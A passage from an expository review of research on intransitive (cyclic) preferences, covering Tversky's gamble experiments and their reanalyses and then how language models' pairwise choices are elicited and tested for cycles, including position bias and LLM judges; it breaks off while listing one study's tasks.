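Amos Tversky printed the prize for each gamble on a card as a number but showed the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc. People could therefore compare prizes easily, but could not easily compare chances that differed by 1/24. He expected some of them to choose by the prize when two gambles were next to each other in the list, and by the chance of winning when the gambles were far apart.

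Tversky called this rule a lexicographic semiorder. The chooser compares one feature first, treats small differences in it as ties, and breaks the ties with a second feature. Mr S. follows the same rule for job offers, with salary first and rank second. Someone who ignores differences of up to 2/24 in the chance of winning takes a over c and c over e for the larger prize, but e over a because its chance is 4/24 higher. With this threshold, five of the ten possible sets of three gambles form a cycle.

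Tversky first tested 18 Harvard students in a short session and kept the eight who chose the larger prize in most of the neighbouring pairs but chose gamble e over gamble a. They returned once a week for five weeks and chose between the gambles in each pair 20 times in total. At the end of each session, they played one of their chosen gambles for real money.

Participant 1 took a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but took a over e only 15% of the time. On all ten pairs, this participant's majority choices match those of someone who ignores differences of up to 2/24 in the chance of winning. Six of the eight participants violated weak stochastic transitivity, five of them significantly by Tversky's test. All the violations were in the direction Tversky had predicted, whereas random choices should have produced cycles in both directions.

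Selecting participants this way is reasonable if the aim is to show that some people choose in cycles, since the eight made new choices in the main experiment. But it means that the result of six out of eight doesn't show how common such people are. The cycles also depended on the gambles. Of 36 other students, 13 met Tversky's selection criterion with these gambles, six when he doubled the gaps between the chances of winning, and eight when he made the gaps between the prizes smaller.

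One participant told Tversky that he chose the higher payoff when two gambles were close and the higher probability when they were far apart. Asked whether this could make his choices intransitive, he replied, "I do not think so, but I am not sure." Like Mr S., he described a single rule for all his choices, which counts against the idea that he changed his mind between them.

In a second experiment, students chose between hypothetical college applicants with scores for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skills. Tversky told them that intellectual ability would matter most but that the scores might not be perfectly reliable, which comes close to recommending a lexicographic semiorder. He selected 15 of 36 students and designed new applicants to match the size of difference each student seemed to ignore. About 31% of the sets of three applicants formed a cycle, compared with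 20% under the best-fitting transitive model and 30% under the lexicographic semiorder.

A lexicographic semiorder ignores some information, but Tversky proved that cycles can occur even when a chooser uses all of it. Suppose a chooser compares two options feature by feature, turns each difference into an advantage for one of them, and adds up the advantages. With three or more features, the choices are certain to be transitive only if each advantage is proportional to the difference in value. If a difference twice as large counts three times as much, some set of options will produce a cycle.

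Ranyard and colleagues fitted a simplified version of this model to Tversky's data and several replications. According to Birnbaum, the model fitted about 85% of the 129 participants acceptably, and about 30% had majority cycles that it could explain. But someone whose ranking changed from week to week could also produce a majority cycle.

### Testing mixtures of rankings

Regenwetter and colleagues used the triangle inequality to test whether mixtures of rankings could explain the choices of Tversky's participants and many other people. Participant 1 took a over c 70% of the time, c over e 60% and e over a 85%. These figures add up to 215%, more than the 200% maximum for a mixture of rankings. But with only 20 trials per pair, chance could easily account for all of this participant's violations (p = 0.34). Six of the eight participants exceeded the limit for at least one set of three gambles,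 but only Participant 3 did so significantly (p = 0.01), with a total of 235% for gambles a, d and e. Participant 6 was borderline (p = 0.05).

In 1985, Iverson and Falmagne corrected Tversky's statistical test and found that only one of the violations of weak stochastic transitivity Tversky had reported was still significant. Few people seem to have noticed, since Regenwetter and colleagues counted 110 later studies that still said Tversky had demonstrated violations of transitivity or of rational choice.

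Regenwetter and colleagues also reanalysed 107 data sets that combined choices from many people. Only 12 fell outside what a mixture of rankings allows, and four did so significantly, about as many as chance would produce. This is weak evidence about individuals, because the choices of people with opposite cycles can cancel out. Two other studies, one of five people and one of 12 birds, had collected many choices from each subject without screening the subjects first. Regenwetter and colleagues found significant violations in none of the people and four of the birds.

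Their own experiment repeated Tversky's with 18 students, without screening them. The students chose between gambles in three sets: his gambles, updated to 2007 prices; a second set with equal average winnings; and a third with prizes such as sandwiches and movie rentals. Each student chose from each pair 20 times. In 36 of the 54 resulting data sets, the choice proportions fitted a mixture of rankings exactly (the paper's text gives 23, but its results table shows 36). Only two of the other 18 violated the model significantly.

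Regenwetter and colleagues point out that two violations in 54 tests are no more than chance would produce. But both came from the same student, each with p below 0.01. If everybody's choices came from mixtures of rankings, the probability that at least one of the 18 students would have p below 0.01 on two of the three sets is at most about 1 in 200. This student may well have been a real exception, unless the test was wrong to assume that choices were independent.

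The experiment shows that hardly anyone reliably follows the rule Tversky described. Someone who did, with the threshold that fits Participant 1, would choose a over c, c over e and e over a almost every time, so the three percentages would add up to close to 300%. In simulations, the test also rejected the mixture model for 77% of 1,000 choosers whose choice probabilities the model does not allow. But the test cannot detect an intransitive chooser whose choice probabilities the model does allow, however many trials there are.

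Some of the students may have had hardly any preferences to test. Regenwetter and colleagues divided the choices in each data set into 20 rounds and counted the cycles among the ten sets of three gambles in each round. The totals per data set ranged from 0 to 55 out of 200, and choosing by coin flip would produce 50 on average.

Other evidence counts against the lexicographic semiorder. In *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007) looked for the cycles it predicts, and Birnbaum later reported that very few of their 1,405 participants chose in cycles systematically. They also tested whether people's choices between prizes depend on the chance of winning them. Suppose one gamble pays $95 with a 95% chance and otherwise $5, while another pays $55 with a 95% chance and otherwise $20. If both chances fall to 10%, someone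 who follows a lexicographic semiorder should make the same choice, because the chances are still equal and the prizes are the same. Even the few people who chose in cycles often violated predictions of this kind, so something else probably caused their cycles.

### Estimating slips from repeated questions

Birnbaum's true-and-error model, which uses repeated questions to separate slips from true preferences, works in five steps:

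1. The researcher asks about all three pairs at least twice in a short session. Other questions come in between, and the options swap places on the screen, so a consistent person has to press different buttons.
2. For each pair, the researcher uses the disagreements between the two answers to estimate the rate of slips.
3. The researcher records the whole pattern of three answers each time. There are eight possible patterns the first time and eight the second, which makes 64 combinations.
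4. A computer finds the three slip rates, and the shares of the eight true patterns, that best reproduce how often each combination occurred.
5. The computer repeats the fit with the shares of the two cycles set to zero. If the fit becomes significantly worse, slips and transitive preferences alone cannot explain the data.

A single pair illustrates the fourth step. Suppose that in 100 sessions somebody picks F twice in 57, G twice in 25, and each once in 18. As before, disagreement in 18% of sessions means a slip rate of 10%. When this person truly prefers F, they pick it twice 81% of the time. When they truly prefer G, they pick F twice only if they slip both times, which happens 1% of the time. A true preference for F in 70 of the sessions therefore gives the observed 57 (0.81 × 70 + 0.01 × 30), although this person picked F on only 66% of trials.

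The model can describe one person over many sessions or many people in one session, in which case the shares are shares of people.

Birnbaum, Navarro-Martinez and colleagues (2016), in *Risky Decision Making*, applied the model to gambles like these:

| Gamble | Possible prizes |
|---|---|
| Best | 90% chance of $96, 5% chance of $14, 5% chance of $12 |
| Middle | 90% chance of $96, 10% chance of $12 |
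| Worst | 85% chance of $96, 5% chance of $90, 10% chance of $12 |

The best gamble is the middle one with half of the $12 outcomes raised to $14, and the worst is the middle one with some of the $96 outcomes reduced to $90. Yet in an earlier study, about 70% of students had chosen the worst over the best in pairs of this kind, perhaps because the worst lists two large prizes and the best lists two small ones. The researchers suspected that people would notice the better gamble in the two simpler comparisons but miss it when comparing the best with the worst. They would then choose the best over the middle, the middle over the worst and the worst over the best.

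Very few participants, if any, truly had this cycle. Participants chose the worse gamble less and less often as the trials went on, although they received no prizes until the end. An analysis of majority choices would have mixed their early and late answers. The study tested only one way of producing cycles, and Birnbaum and colleagues note that failing to find cycles doesn't guarantee that transitivity always holds.

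### Cycles in an unexpected direction

Butler and Pogrebna had more success in 2018 with gambles designed to test the rule of preferring the likelier winner. A hundred people chose between gambles in 11 sets of three, each gamble with three equally likely prizes. In one set, the prizes in pounds were:

- X: 15, 15 or 3
- Y: 10 in every case
- Z: 27, 5 or 5

As with the Steinhaus–Trybula gambles, the rule predicts a cycle of X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X if the draws are independent. Each person chose from every pair twice, and ranked the three gambles between the first and second set of choices.

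*Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model* (Birnbaum, 2020) found that many people did choose in a cycle, but usually in the opposite direction to the one predicted. In the set above, 59 of the 100 participants chose Y over X, Z over Y and X over Z the first time, and 26 of them did so the second time too. Nobody gave the predicted cycle both times. Birnbaum estimated that 51% of participants truly had the unexpected cycle in this set (confidence interval 40% to 62%). The estimates for two other sets were 34% and 38%, and the average across all 11 sets was 18%. He considers the evidence convincing in those three sets.

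Neither slips nor rapid changes of mind explain these figures well. Birnbaum estimated slip rates of 26%, 10% and 12% for the set above. With these rates, the ranking most likely to produce the unexpected cycle by accident is X, Z, Y, but even if all 100 people had that ranking, only about four would give the cycle twice. If people instead made no slips but drew a new ranking independently before every choice, they would give any particular cycle at most 8 times in 27, or about 30% of the time, compared with the 59% observed in the first round.

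Regret theory predicts the direction of the unexpected cycle. It assumes that people compare what they get with what they could have got, and that large differences matter out of proportion to their size. Someone might choose Y over X to avoid getting £3 instead of £10, Z over Y to avoid missing out on £27, and X over Z to avoid getting £5 instead of £15. The last choice also requires an extra pound to matter less when the prizes are large. But regret theory has done badly in other experiments. Repeating the questions also cannot rule out relabelling, in which £3 with regret counts as a different outcome from £3 alone.

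The ranking task complicates the estimate of 51%. After completing it, 33 of the 59 people with the unexpected cycle gave a different pattern, while only 13 people switched to the cycle. If slips alone caused the switches, both kinds should have been about equally common, and the true-and-error model fits this set poorly. Putting the gambles in order may have led some people to make their choices consistent. The model fits the other two sets with high estimates much better. In those sets, 12 and 17 people repeated the same cycle.

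Two rounds of choices also can't show whether many people occasionally make cyclical choices or a few people always do. Birnbaum tried to find out in a 2021 study that used four of the same 11 sets.

### The same choices sixty times

Birnbaum had 24 students choose from every pair of gambles 60 times, twice in each of 30 short sessions, all within two hours. A single draw from an urn settled both gambles in a pair, which makes the likelier winner easier to see but still produces a cycle. He excluded two students who answered almost at random.

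Of the remaining 22 students, 20 usually gave transitive answers. Seven showed statistically significant cycles at least part of the time, and cycles made up about 14% of all estimated true patterns. One student followed the cycle of likelier winners 95% of the time. Another mostly gave other patterns for 21 sessions, then gave this cycle for every set in the last eight sessions, a total of 192 choices. The questions came in random order, so changes of mind could explain these choices only if the student's ranking kept changing to suit each pair shown.

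This second student's overall choice proportions satisfied the triangle inequality in all four sets, so testing those proportions alone would not have revealed the cycle.

The student may have found a quick way to answer, such as counting the colours of marble on which each gamble paid more. The students took part for course credit, and only three of them would win a prize. But a shortcut can also make people look transitive. Five students who usually chose transitively failed checks in which one option was obviously better more than half the time. One check offered $8 for certain or a gamble that paid $10, $9 or $8. These students apparently chose the safer option without noticing that it could never pay more. Two of them did this every time and were 99% consistent with their own earlier answers.

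The cycle most common in Butler and Pogrebna's data largely disappeared. Birnbaum estimated that it accounted for 2% of true patterns in the set where he had previously estimated 51%. The participants came from a different population, answered many more questions, and did not rank the gambles in between, so it is hard to say which difference mattered. Cycles in choices between gambles evidently depend a good deal on the procedure.

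Preferences also changed over time. The students reversed 13.5% of their choices within a session and 18.1% between sessions, and 21 of the 22 tended to reverse more choices as the time between sessions increased. The statistical test used by Regenwetter and colleagues requires the assumption that people draw a new ranking independently for every choice, and this result counts against it. The result also suggests that preferences between such gambles can change within two hours, although slips seem to account for most of the reversals.

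Similar evidence comes from an experiment by Müller-Trede and colleagues, which used unfamiliar features and missing information instead of gambles between familiar sums of money. They did this to make people's judgements depend on which options were being compared. Birnbaum reports that when Müller-Trede reanalysed the data with the true-and-error model, five of the 22 participants showed the predicted cycle significantly often.

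### Fast choices

Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, look for cycles by measuring how long people take to choose. People usually take longer and make more mistakes when two options are close in value, so mistakes tend to be slow. If a cycle is due to a mistake, at least one of its choices should usually be slow. A cycle made up entirely of fast choices is therefore more likely to reflect what the person wants.

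They applied this idea to two earlier experiments with gambles similar to Tversky's. In one, 60 people made 960 choices each. In the other, 30 people made 200 choices each in a brain scanner. As a first check, they counted a pair as fast if a person's average time for it was below that person's median. On average, 54% of a person's majority cycles consisted entirely of fast pairs in the first experiment, and 90% did in the second.

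Their main test is stricter. For every possible deadline, they count only the choices a person made before it. They conclude that the person prefers x to y if the person had chosen x at least as often as y by every deadline, and more often by some. To justify this, they assume that the strength of a person's preference varies from trial to trial around a fixed average, and that stronger preferences produce faster choices. When x passes the test, preferences at or above any given strength favour x at least as often as y, so the average must favour x, whatever the shape of the random variation.

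Two people from the scanner experiment show how the test works. One chose as follows:

- $500 with a 29% chance over $475 with a 32% chance, on 55% of trials
- $475 with a 32% chance over $450 with a 35% chance, on 80%
- $450 with a 35% chance over $500 with a 29% chance, on 60%

One person's majority choices formed a cycle, but the $450 gamble wasn't ahead at every deadline in the last pair, so Alós-Ferrer and colleagues draw no conclusion from them. The other person chose a 41% chance of $400 over a 38% chance of $425 on 65% of trials, the $425 gamble over the $450 one on 90%, and the $450 gamble over the $400 one on 60%. The favourite in each pair was ahead at every deadline, so they conclude that this person's preferences are intransitive.

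The test was conclusive for every pair in about 21% of potential cycles in the first experiment and 54% in the second. Of these, an average of 19.2% per person in the first experiment and 13.8% in the second were intransitive. Individual rates ranged from 2% to 40% in the first experiment and from zero to half in the second. The test confirmed 19% of the majority cycles people actually produced in the first experiment and 40% in the second. The rest may be due to noise or to intransitive preferences that the test could not detect.

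Tiredness does not seem to explain the intransitive cycles, because their share did not differ significantly between the first and second halves of the sessions. People often accepted a series of slightly smaller prizes for slightly better chances, then accepted a much worse chance for a much larger prize, as the second person did. This is the reverse of Tversky's cycle. A lexicographic semiorder can produce it too, but only if the person looks at the prize first and ignores small differences in it.

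The proof concerns exact probabilities, however, and the experiments only estimate them. In the scanner experiment, a 60% majority means 12 choices out of 20, and someone who is guessing will pick a given option at least that often about a quarter of the time. An option is less likely to stay ahead at every deadline by chance, but chance may still explain some of the apparent cycles.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues argue that their test also rules out mixtures of rankings. Suppose someone follows the rankings F-G-H, G-H-F and H-F-G equally often. The person will choose F over G two times in three, but the two options are one place apart in the rankings that favour F and two places apart in G-H-F, so choices of G should be especially quick. At early deadlines G will then be ahead, and the test will not indicate a preference for F.

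This argument works only if people choose faster when the options are further apart in their ranking. Jim's adviser, who always picks the nearest meeting place, may see at a glance which is nearest and answer equally quickly every day. Each majority choice will then be ahead by two to one at every deadline, and the test will wrongly indicate an intransitive preference. Plenty of evidence shows that close decisions usually take longer. But the participants took only about two seconds per choice in one experiment and one and a half in the other. People who choose that quickly may be following simple rules, such as going by the prize for a while and then by the chance of winning. Asking each question twice within a few minutes, as Birnbaum does, would help to distinguish these people from those with a stable cycle.

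## How a language model's choices are turned into preferences

To test whether a person's cycle is stable, researchers repeat their questions and hope that the person's preferences last and that earlier answers don't affect later ones. With a language model, they can usually ensure both by asking the same unchanging model each question without showing it the others, so a change of mind cannot explain a cycle. But a model's answers can depend heavily on how researchers lay out the question, and some layouts produce a perfect cycle from a model that has no preference among the options.

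### From a prompt to a recorded choice

A language model receives a text, called the prompt, and assigns a probability to every token (a word, part of a word or a symbol) that could come next. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The software picks at random in proportion to the model's probabilities when the temperature is set to 1, and picks the most probable token when the temperature is set to 0.

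In a typical forced-choice prompt, the researcher describes two options, F and G, labels one A and the other B, and tells the model to answer with one letter. If F was option A and the model answers "A", the researcher records a choice of F over G. *Benchmarking the rationality of AI decision making using the transitivity axiom* (2025) points out that repeated answers may differ, so a test of transitivity needs a probabilistic model of choice, as it does with people.

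In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) measured choice probabilities without sampling. They showed five models pairs of morally wrong acts, asked which was worse, and recorded the probabilities of "1" and "2" as the first token of the answer. These values, rescaled to add up to 1, are the choice probabilities for that prompt, and repeating the prompt gives the same values. The method captures an answer before any reasoning, so the researchers had to switch off the models' reasoning modes. It also still requires a transcription rule.

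### What a change of mind would mean

Suppose a researcher asks a model the three questions of the running example in three fresh conversations. The model's weights, the numbers set by training, stay fixed, and the prompt at t3 contains nothing about the choices at t1 and t2. The model therefore has the same probability of choosing H over F at t3 as it had at t1, and the researcher could have asked all three questions at once on three computers. We can still date the preference relation, but the dates don't help explain the model's choices.

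This rules out both a lasting change of preference and a brief one at t3, so the cycle must come either from the choice probabilities or from chance in drawing the answers. For example, suppose a model chooses F over G 80% of the time, G over H 80% and F over H 60%. Its majority choices are transitive, but if the researcher asks each question once, the answers will form the cycle F over G, G over H, H over F about 26% of the time. Nothing carries over from one answer to the next, even if each answer is described as the result of a momentary ranking. The model also can't become more consistent with practice, whereas Davidson and Carlsmith's subjects did.

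Commercial services do not always give the same answer to the same question, even at temperature 0. Jee and Shaw (2026), in *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models*, gave eight models the same film comparisons ten times each. Three models gave the same answer every time. The other five each gave their majority answer at least 95.9% of the time on average.

If the researcher asks all three questions in one conversation, the earlier questions and answers become part of the next prompt. A model that has just chosen F over G and G over H may then choose F over H because that is consistent with its earlier answers. This is closer to a person who remembers earlier choices, although the model's weights still don't change. The researcher can also rewrite the earlier answers and ask the third question again to see whether the choice changes, which nobody could do with a person.

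The closest evidence comes from *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025), in which preference questions followed long stretches of unrelated programming work. The estimated utilities hardly changed as the programming text grew longer. But that text contained no earlier preference questions, so the result doesn't show how one choice affects the next.

Preferences can change in the ordinary sense if the company running the service replaces the model during a study. Answers before and after the update then come from different systems, so the preference relation should be dated. Autenrieth (2026), in *How AI Systems Think About Education*, guarded against this by using a dated version of GPT-5.1 and collecting the answers within a few weeks at most. Wasson and colleagues' queries ran for nearly twelve weeks. In a study that long, repeating some early questions at the end would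 be a useful check.

### Cycles made by the layout

Imagine a model that always picks whichever option comes first. The researcher can get almost any result from it:

| Pairs as the researcher lists them | Model's choices | Majority preferences |
|---|---|---|
| (F,G), (G,H), (H,F) | F, G, H | A cycle |
| (F,G), (G,H), (F,H) | F, G, F | The ranking F, G, H |
| Each pair in both orders | Each option once per pair | Three ties |

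If the researcher picks the order of each pair at random, this model produces a cycle a quarter of the time, the same rate as choosing by coin flip. Presenting each pair in both orders prevents these cycles only if the researcher keeps the resulting ties. If the researcher breaks the ties by coin flip, cycles return at the same rate.

A weaker habit of picking the first option is harder to remove. Suppose a model has no preference but picks the first option 90% of the time, and the researcher collects five answers in each order. The ten answers will split evenly for only about 46% of pairs. By majority rule, the other pairs will count as strict preferences, and about 4% of triples will form a cycle even if the researcher records every tie as a tie.

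Mazeika and colleagues think that models express indifference by choosing the same position when the options are swapped. When they offered GPT-4o $3,000 or a car, it answered "A" in both orders. With $10,000 it chose the money in both orders, and with $1,000 it chose the car. They also found that averaging over both orders made a model's choices easier to predict from a single set of utilities.

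The car example resembles Savage's test for indifference, in which a small bonus should reverse the choice, but the steps here are thousands of dollars. GPT-4o may have had a slight preference between $3,000 and the car that was too weak to overcome its tendency to answer "A". The better predictions don't settle whether it was indifferent, because averaging the two orders would also help if the effect of position had nothing to do with indifference. A researcher who can read the model's probabilities may still detect a slight preference. A model that picks F with probability 0.99 when F comes first and 0.05 when it comes second has an average probability of 0.52 of picking F, though ten sampled answers would usually give a tie.

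Wasson and colleagues analysed the two orders separately. Their options were violations of seven moral principles, such as loyalty and care for people's physical well-being. They used six sets of examples, ranging from the most to the least serious, with five models and two orders, which gave 60 sets of choices. The majority choices formed a ranking in 36 of the 60. If every choice were a coin flip, seven options would form a ranking about once in 416 attempts.

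Swapping the positions of the options in each pair changed the ranking, or the list of transitivity violations, in 26 of 30 cases. In one of Grok's sets, the ranking almost reversed. A model that chose only by position would behave this way, because swapping every pair would reverse all its choices. Transitive choices in one order are therefore not enough to show that a model ranks the options by their content.

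When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's probabilities over all the sets and both orders, four of the five models had transitive majority preferences, and their rankings were nearly the same. GPT-5.2's ranking matched none of the individual sets. They call the result an artefact of averaging. This seems a little too dismissive, because averaging alone would be unlikely to give four models the same first and last principles. But human raters had judged the examples of physical harm more serious than the examples of disloyalty in every set, so the shared ranking may partly reflect the choice of examples.

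### Labels, wording and refusals

Labels can produce a cycle in the same way as position. If F is labeled "red" and G "blue" in the first question, G "red" and H "blue" in the second, and H "red" and F "blue" in the third, a model that always answers "red" will choose in a cycle. Showing each pair in both orders won't help if each option keeps its label when the order is swapped. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) requires, as a formal condition on a model's preferences, that an option have the same utility whatever its label.

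Mazeika and colleagues changed the labels, language, punctuation and phrasing of the question for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, and found that the estimated utilities remained highly correlated. This suggests that the overall ranking is stable under such changes. It is weaker evidence about cycles, which may depend on a few close comparisons that can reverse without much effect on a correlation over many outcomes.

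Wording matters more when it changes what the question is about. Jee and Shaw asked four models which of two films they preferred, which they liked more, and which was closer to their taste. The correlations between the three rankings averaged 0.84 to 0.88 per model, about the same as between repeated runs with one wording. But when they asked which film the model would recommend to a general audience, the correlation with the other rankings was only about 0.3. A researcher who combined answers about preference with answers about recommendation could easily find cycles, but these would not show that either set of answers was intransitive.

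Models may also refuse to choose. Suppose a model declines to answer 90% of the time, picks F 8% of the time and picks G 2% of the time. If the researcher discards the refusals, p(F,G) is 0.8, which looks like a clear preference. Counting refusals as ties would give near indifference. Dropping the pair makes the model look more transitive, because no cycle can include a pair that isn't in the data. Researchers can report how often the model picks one of the options, and *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* proposes an index for this. In Wasson and colleagues' study, the two permitted answers accounted for at least 98% of the probability on average in every model, so refusals made little difference.

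### Utility Engineering

Mazeika and colleagues investigated whether models have coherent values or give unrelated answers to separate questions. They wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth, and tested 18 open-source and five proprietary models. Each prompt described two outcomes and asked, "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" They presented each pair in both orders, usually sampled ten answers per prompt at temperature 1, and combined the counts into a choice probability for the pair.

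Five hundred outcomes form 124,750 pairs, so the researchers asked about only some of them. They started with a random selection of pairs in which every outcome appeared equally often, and estimated utilities from the answers. They then added pairs of outcomes that had similar estimated utilities and had appeared in few comparisons, and estimated the utilities again.

Their statistical model is a version of Thurstone's. Each outcome has a utility that varies at random around a mean μ with variance σ², independently of the other outcomes. The probability of choosing x over y is:

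P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts a distance in standard deviations into a probability. If the mean for x is one unit higher than the other mean and each variance is 1/2, the square root is 1 and the model chooses x 84% of the time. If each variance is 2, the square root is 2 and it chooses x 69% of the time. A computer searches for the means and variances that best reproduce the observed choices.

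Mazeika and colleagues measured transitivity by drawing random triples of outcomes and calculating the probability that a model's preferences among them formed a cycle. This probability fell sharply as models became larger and more capable, to below 1% for the largest. Larger models also chose more decisively, and a single set of utilities predicted their choices more accurately.

These trends may be partly the same one. As with people, a model that departs less often from a fixed ranking has fewer cycles, and one that did so in only 1% of choices would have cycles in about 1% of triples. Larger models may therefore have fewer cycles because they answer less randomly, rather than because they have acquired a ranking that smaller models lack. But decisiveness alone would not produce so few cycles, since a model with a firm but arbitrary answer for every pair would still have cycles in a quarter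 of triples. A rate below 1% is strong evidence that most of these choices follow something close to a ranking.

The overall rate of cycles is weaker evidence about difficult choices. If a triple includes a devastating asteroid, that outcome will presumably lose both of its comparisons, so no cycle can form. The outcomes vary so much that many triples probably contain an easy comparison like this. Choosing extra pairs with similar utilities may have made the sampled comparisons harder, but a separate rate for triples of closely matched outcomes would be better evidence.

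### What a good fit shows

In the fitted model, the probability of choosing x over y is above one half exactly when x has the higher mean. Since the means are numbers, the majority preferences it predicts are always transitive, whatever the real choices look like. Under such a model, as Chawla and colleagues note, any apparent intransitivity counts as noise. (They add that it must also satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, but that isn't guaranteed when the variances differ, as they can in Mazeika and colleagues' version.)

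The accuracy with which fitted utilities predict a model's choices is evidence about whether those choices are transitive. The existence of fitted utilities is not, because they can be estimated even from choices that form a cycle. If the majority choices among three options form a cycle, no set of mean utilities can predict more than two of the three correctly. Researchers can also hold back some pairs, estimate the utilities from the rest, and test how well they predict the missing choices.

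In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) repeated the procedure with seven newer models and outcomes such as saving a number of lives in a particular country. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, but the other 5.6% could still create cycles. About 5% of triples would be cyclic if the choices that break the ranking were scattered at random among the pairs, but there might be hardly any cycles if those choices were all between neighbours in the ranking, because swapping two neighbours just gives another ranking. Accuracy can't distinguish these cases, so researchers also need to count cycles. Zhou and Ackerman report that their transitivity checks also passed.

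In Autenrieth's study, GPT-5.1 compared all pairs of 144 descriptions of how an AI system might behave in education. The fitted utilities predicted 92.8% of the comparisons, and only 22 of 10,000 sampled triples formed a cycle. If the wrong predictions had been scattered at random, about 670 triples would have formed one. Most of the wrong predictions were therefore probably on ties or close comparisons, which is consistent with the model splitting its answers exactly evenly on 9.9% of pairs.

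But the design made cycles unlikely. Autenrieth wrote three versions of each of 48 principles, one that followed it, one that was neutral and one that violated it. If GPT-5.1 always preferred the versions that followed a principle to neutral ones, and neutral ones to those that violated a principle, a cycle could form only among three versions of the same kind. Such triples make up about 11% of the total, so the 22 cycles would be about 2% of the triples where a cycle was possible. That is about ten times the rate across all triples, but far below the 25% expected if each choice were a coin flip.

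A good fit also doesn't show that the model has a disposition that extends beyond such questions. Zhou and Ackerman told the models that if their essay, translation or other work won a competition, a sponsor would fund a certain outcome. Judges preferred work done for outcomes the model had ranked highly 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance. Telling the models to make a serious effort raised the quality of their work, so the judges could detect improvement.

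Mazeika and colleagues had found more transfer in a different test. When the largest models answered open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, they named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. This test is closer to the original procedure because the model is still stating a choice. The competition result matters little if a preference is simply a pattern of choice, but it matters more if a preference should also affect how hard an agent works for something.

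### Films and a single-ranking baseline

In their film study, published in August 2026, Jee and Shaw compared the cycles they observed with those a noisy ranking would produce. They chose 200 films, of which 80 were critically acclaimed, 80 were commercially successful, and 40 were both. Each of the eight models made 20,000 choices at temperature 0, with the two films in random order. All eight tended to choose critically acclaimed films over commercial successes.

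For each language model, Jee and Shaw estimated the films' strengths with the Bradley–Terry model, another way to turn pairwise choices into a single ranking. It gives every film a positive strength and assumes that the chance of choosing a film is its share of the pair's total strength. A film with strength 2 is therefore chosen over one with strength 1 two-thirds of the time. They then simulated choices from the estimated strengths, using the same pairs that the language model had compared and the same number of comparisons for each. They also simulated coin flips on those pairs.

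| Source of the choices | Share of triples that form a cycle |
|---|---|
| Coin flips | 25% |
| One ranking with Bradley–Terry noise | 16.1–19.9% |
| The eight models | 3.8–12.7% |

Using the same pairs makes the comparison fair, because the researchers deliberately asked more often about films of similar strength, where cycles are more likely. Every model had fewer cycles than both of its baselines, so intransitive preferences aren't needed to explain the number of cycles.

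Randomness in drawing the answers is an unlikely explanation for the remaining cycles. The Bradley–Terry baseline draws every winner at random, whereas the models' answers at temperature 0 were almost fixed. Three models gave perfectly consistent answers when Jee and Shaw repeated the same questions, yet they had cycles in at least 3.8% of triples. If they had followed a single ranking that consistently, they would have had none. The order in which the films were presented is a better explanation, since a film might come first in one comparison and second in the next. The researchers could test this by asking about the films in each cycle again in both orders.

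The fitted strengths predicted between 68.9% and 83.0% of held-out choices, depending on the model. The comparisons emphasized closely matched films, which probably explains some of the errors.

### Cycles when models judge answers

Developers often use one language model to judge the answers of others. The judge reads an instruction and two answers, and picks the better one. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, took three models' answers to each instruction in a standard test set and checked whether the judge's three pairwise preferences were transitive. They averaged each preference over both orders of showing the two answers. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, ran a similar check with Llama models as judges.

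| Judge | Study | Intransitive cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | Xu and colleagues | 4.0–8.5% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Xu and colleagues | 20.9–22.9% |
| Llama-3-70B | Tripathi and colleagues | 7.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | Tripathi and colleagues | 10.8% |

Within each study, the stronger judge was more transitive. The figures from the two studies aren't strictly comparable, because the studies used different answers and Tripathi and colleagues counted every case in which the judge preferred A to B and B to C but did not prefer A to C. All four judges are now old models.

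GPT-3.5-Turbo did little better than coin flips, apparently because it mostly chose answers by their position. For more than 96% of instructions, at least one of its three preferences reversed when the answers swapped places. Averaging over both orders then left many of its probabilities close to one half, where tiny differences decide which answer counts as preferred. Compared with assigning positions at random, averaging made GPT-4-Turbo's preferences more transitive and GPT-3.5-Turbo's slightly less so.

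GPT-4-Turbo had the most cycles when the three models were about equally good. A few cycles remained even for instructions where position did not affect any of its preferences, so position was not the only cause. But Xu and colleagues found no cycles among 20 models when they averaged GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over all the instructions, which again shows that averaging can hide cycles in individual choices.

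In Xu and colleagues' experiments, letting the judge declare a tie led to more intransitivity than forcing a choice. One reason may be that judges seldom use the option. Tripathi and colleagues compared answers that followed their instructions equally well but differed in style. Judges called 2% to 7% of these pairs a tie, although they gave both answers the same score 85% to 93% of the time when scoring each one separately.

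Reasoning before answering reduced position bias in Xu and colleagues' study but increased intransitivity. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) also found more intransitivity when judges reasoned first, even though their judgements became more accurate. Sampling long reasoning may add randomness, or the judge may consider different features in each comparison, as Mr S. did with rank and salary. Repeating each comparison several times would help to distinguish these explanations, as it does with people.

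## Whether cycles in language models' choices are more than noise

When eight language models compared films, their choices formed fewer cycles than a single noisy ranking would have produced, so noise seemed enough to explain the cycles. Chawla and colleagues, who studied other models and tasks, argue that no single ranking, however noisy, could have produced the choices they recorded, and that a mixture of several consistent rankings explains them better. Those choices probably do contain more than sampling noise, but the case for several rankings is weaker than they suggest.

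### Testing for a single ranking

They used seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with 7 to 35 billion parameters. In each of four tasks, a model compared 50 items two at a time:

- Which of two jokes is funnier?
- Which of two people should a runaway car hit?
- Which of two US cities has more people?
- Which of two radioactive isotopes has the longer half-life?

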